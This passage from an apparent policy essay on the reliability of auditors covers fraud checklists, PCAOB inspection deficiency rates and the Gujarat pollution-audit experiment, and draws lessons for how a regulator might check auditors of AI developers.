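All of these are laboratory tasks. Wood's auditors worked alone on a short written case for about 25 minutes, while a real assessment takes hours spread over several days and is reviewed by a manager or partner. Wood cites an earlier study in which irrelevant facts influenced senior auditors but not partners or experienced managers, so review could correct some of the error.

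The official lists have also changed. The checklist in Asare and Wright's experiment followed SAS 82, an American auditing standard from 1997 with 25 warning signs. Moyes explains that its successor, SAS 99, has 42, grouped by the "fraud triangle" of incentive, opportunity and attitude. The grouping is meant to encourage auditors to consider the signs together, for example by asking whether a manager who needs to meet a target also has the means to falsify sales.

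Wood's experiment doesn't test this redesign, because the experiment's checklist took warning signs from SAS 99 but grouped them under management, industry and operating conditions. If reassuring answers cause dilution, a longer list could make it worse, so the new grouping would have to more than offset any added dilution from the 17 extra items.

Another approach is to change how auditors use warning signs. *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, an experimental study, found that auditors identified more relevant fraud risks when prompted to link warning signs to what managers were trying to achieve. This prompt leaves much more to judgement than a yes-or-no list, so auditors might find more risks but agree less on which ones matter.

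Wood suggests either having a senior auditor fill in the checklist and a manager judge the risk, or calculating the risk rating from the answers. A calculated rating would be the same for any two auditors who ticked the same boxes, but its accuracy would depend on the weight given to each answer, and auditors disagree about those weights. In Moyes's survey, external and internal auditors differed significantly on how well 17 of the 42 signs detect fraud.

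According to NC State's *Study IDs Best ‘Red Flags’ Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud*, the benchmarks that auditors most often use to assess fraud risk are less effective than some they use less often.

### What the American regulator finds

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects finished audits, and Brundage and colleagues would model a regulator of AI auditors on it. Its most serious category of deficiency, "Part I.A", generally means the auditor did not obtain enough appropriate evidence to support the audit opinion. According to Thomson Reuters, the PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones every three years.

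Ho and Flook (2026) report that the Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell to 8% in the 2025 inspections. Together with Thomson Reuters' earlier figures, this gives the following series:

| Inspection year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four audits with Part I.A deficiencies | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

Other firms do worse. The PCAOB put the deficiency rate across all inspected firms at 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports further improvement across a broad range of firms in 2025.

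The recent fall in these deficiencies is large enough to raise doubts. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* says that inspectors found them in 18 of 64 EY audits in 2024 and three of 64 in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) points out that improvement would normally slow as the deficiency rate approached zero, but it sped up.

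Auditors may have improved, but inspectors may also have become more lenient or picked easier audits. *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms* (Ellis, 2026) notes that the PCAOB's leadership was replaced and its budget cut within the past year, under pressure from the Trump administration to deregulate. That makes leniency plausible but doesn't prove it. The choice of audits can matter a great deal, since *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports faults in 66% of the brokerage audits that the PCAOB inspected in 2025.

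### Why a deficiency rate doesn't measure agreement

A deficiency rate can't show whether two auditors would reach the same opinion, because the inspectors assess one auditor's work instead of having a second auditor repeat it. The opinion may also be right despite the deficiency, since a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts are materially misstated (PCAOB, 2026). For example, if one auditor tests revenue thoroughly and another barely tests it, both may approve the same accurate accounts, but the PCAOB would still fault the second audit.

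The rate also doesn't show whether two teams of inspectors would fault the same audits. If two teams inspected the same 64 audits and each faulted five, both would report a rate of 8%, even if they faulted entirely different ones.

Inspectors could well disagree, because they have to judge how much evidence is "sufficient". Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026) reports that George Botic, a board member, has asked whether a formal definition of audit quality would give inspectors and firms a common benchmark. A definition might help, but if it relied on words like "sufficient", each inspector would still have to make the same judgement.

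The PCAOB could learn more by giving its current inspectors a random sample of audit files from 2023, without telling them the original results. If they again found deficiencies in about 26% of the Big Four files, that would suggest audits have improved since 2023, whereas a rate near 8% would suggest inspectors have become more lenient. Comparing the results file by file would also show how often two teams of inspectors fault the same audit.

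## Pollution audits in Gujarat: paying and checking the auditor

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors, just as American companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. This gave the auditors a reason to report what their clients wanted. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when someone other than the factory chooses the auditor, pays them and checks their readings.

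### An auditor the plant could replace

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because state inspections seemed to be failing to enforce pollution limits. Each year, highly polluting plants had to hire an audit firm. Its staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and sent a standard report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

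The system required auditors to have relevant degrees, limited a firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, and let the regulator bar firms that filed false reports. But plants could still look for a lenient auditor, so a reputation for leniency helped auditors win clients.

The prices suggest that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000.

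The regulator barely reviewed the audits, and regulators, auditors and people at the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. A rule requiring auditors to disclose their funding, as the AEF-1 standard does for AI evaluators, would probably have changed little, because everyone already knew who paid them.

### Four changes at once

The trial ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. Of these, 240 kept the usual system. For the other 233, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

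- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to cover the average cost and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks of a random 20% of the readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

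The accuracy score was an average, across pollutants, of

(auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

Errors in opposite directions cancel in this formula, so an auditor who reported one water pollutant too low and another equally far too high could score as well as one who got both right. The formula therefore measures overall strictness, not agreement on each reading. This suited Gujarat, where pollution varied from day to day and the main worry was that auditors would underreport it.

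To measure the usual system, the researchers also had the colleges back-check some plants under it near the end of the second year. The auditors there did not know they might be back-checked, and the regulator never saw the results.

### Readings just below the limit

The results are clearest for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the table shows the share of readings between 75% and 100% of that limit.

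| | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the back-checks found that 59% did.

The back-checks did not cluster just below the limit as the auditors' readings did, which rules out two innocent explanations for the clustering. If plants had been saving money by cleaning their smoke only as much as the law requires, or if the regulator had set a limit that most plants just met, the back-checks would have clustered there too.

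Plants also knew when the auditor was coming, so some may have run their filters that day and switched them off later. This could explain part of the gap between the two sets of readings, but not why so many of the auditors' figures fell in one narrow band.

The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than taking a proper sample, which would mean that auditors misreported clean plants as well as dirty ones.

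The trial never sent two ordinary auditors to the same plant, but they would probably have agreed. Suppose each of them passed 93% of plants on particulates without looking at the smoke. They would give the same answer for

0.93² + 0.07² ≈ 87%

of plants. Their agreement with the back-checks could be at most 48%, because the back-checks passed only 41% of plants and the auditors failed only 7%.

Kappa would be zero in this example. But if plants told both auditors what to write, the auditors would agree perfectly, and even kappa would not reveal the problem.

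Under the usual system, about 84.5% of auditors' readings across the eight pollutants analysed met the legal limits, compared with 55.7% of back-check readings. The new system reduced this 29-percentage-point gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors' particulate readings still clustered below the limit more than the back-checks did.

A single mismatch doesn't prove that an auditor lied, because the typical back-check took place 10 days after the audit, and a plant could emit 140 milligrams on one day and 160 on another. But such changes should go in both directions, so they can't explain why auditors' readings were lower on average.

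### The same firms reported differently

The same audit firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. This comparison was possible because nine firms worked under both systems in 2009 and 15 did in 2010. The result suggests that the new system did not work only by attracting more honest auditors.

These firms evidently knew how to report high readings but did so less often for clients who had chosen and paid them. Calibration would not have solved this problem, because it helps auditors agree on what a rule means but does not remove a reason to ignore it.

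### What the design can't separate

The trial shows that the four changes worked together, but not what each one contributed. There were too few plants to test them separately.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could have collected the higher fee and still invented readings. With back-checks but no random assignment, they would still have needed to please their clients. Random assignment would have achieved little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. These arguments are plausible, but the trial did not test them.

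Pay for accuracy started a year later than the other changes, so there is some separate evidence on its effect. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend and to the other plants. But the researchers also used the first year's readings to show auditors how the accuracy score worked, and some auditors may have responded to this feedback more than to the money.

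The back-checks themselves may also have made reporting more accurate. Under the usual system, audit firms reported more accurately if one of their client plants had recently received a back-check, perhaps because they realised it could happen again. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. It suggests that a regulator who wants to know how reliable audits normally are should make some back-checks before auditors hear about them.

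### Cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

This pattern fits the way the regulator used penalties, which made an accurate report a serious threat only to the worst polluters. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power or water in fewer than 10% of cases. For readings more than 10 times the limit, it made these threats in over 70% of cases.

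The size of the effect is uncertain because a few plants under the usual system had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the high readings were genuine, since those plants had a history of violations.

About 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, and the researchers suspect that under the usual system these included especially dirty plants. A truthful auditor can't help with a plant that avoids the audit. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have started to collude with the people checking them.

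### Letting officials choose whom to inspect

The same four economists ran a second experiment at the same time, on the regulator's own inspections (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They doubled the inspection rate for some plants and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. Compliance rose only slightly, and the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections officials chose themselves.

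The weak response probably did not result from officials ignoring the extra inspections. According to Duflo and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018), the experiment covered 960 plants, half of them in the extra-inspection group, and the officials who decided on penalties did not know which group a report came from.

When officials could choose which plants to inspect, they concentrated on suspected polluters. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those that officials expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. This estimate comes from a simulation and depends on the researchers' model of how plants and officials behave, but the direct comparison of extreme violators also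 favours the officials' choices.

Officials seem to have known things that were not in their own pollution records. Duflo and colleagues did not share their final measurements with the regulator, but plants that these measurements put at five or more times a limit were still inspected more often. Among plants not assigned extra inspections, they received about 0.67 more inspections over the next year than compliant plants did, compared with an average of 1.4. The difference remained after accounting for the regulator's latest readings, so officials may have relied on other signs, such as complaints from neighbours.

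Their information was still poor, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The supplement's simulations also suggest that a poorly informed regulator should concentrate its inspections on the few plants it most strongly suspects, but that with better information it should spread them more widely, to include moderately dirty plants that would be cheap to clean up.

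This kind of discretion can make inspections less reproducible but more useful. Suppose 20 of 100 plants are serious polluters. Inspecting 20 plants at random would find four of them on average. Two officials with different local knowledge might each choose 20 plants and find 12 serious polluters, with only six found by both. Their results would differ considerably, but each official would have found three times as many serious polluters as a random search.

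The plants that officials choose to inspect are a poor guide to the average plant, though. Each official in the example would find serious pollution at 60% of the plants they visited, when the true rate is 20%. An AI regulator could let auditors choose most of their tests, to make use of their knowledge, but assign a few at random so that auditors and developers can each be compared fairly with their peers.

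### Choosing a target and scoring it

The inspection experiment changed which plants inspectors visited, not how they took readings or decided whether a reading broke the rules. It therefore does not show that inspectors should also have discretion over scores, because an official can be very good at guessing which plant is dirty and still record its pollution inaccurately.

AI auditors choose a target when they decide to examine a risky internal model instead of the public product, and they score when they decide that 3 successful attacks out of 200 are acceptable. Evidence that auditors choose targets well is not a reason to trust their scoring.

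Auditors' accuracy was easier to check in Gujarat than it would be in most AI audits because the amount of dust in a boiler's smoke has a true value. A second team could back-check a reading by measuring the same quantity with the same method, and the regulator could pay auditors according to how close their readings came to the second team's. Back-checks could miss errors in the method itself, since these would have affected both readings.

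There is no true value of this kind for whether an AI developer's safeguards are adequate. If a regulator paid auditors for matching a second auditor's rating, it would reward agreement rather than accuracy, and auditors could earn the bonus by guessing what their colleagues usually say.

A second auditor can recheck some AI audit items much as they would a chemical reading. They can compare a file's digital fingerprint with the release version's, or repeat 200 attacks on a saved copy of the model and count how many succeed.

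For other items, a regulator could create a known answer by planting a flaw. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) to change something at random and see whether the person monitoring it reports the change. Blind auditing games already do something similar with AI models, and a regulator could also pay auditors who find the flaw.
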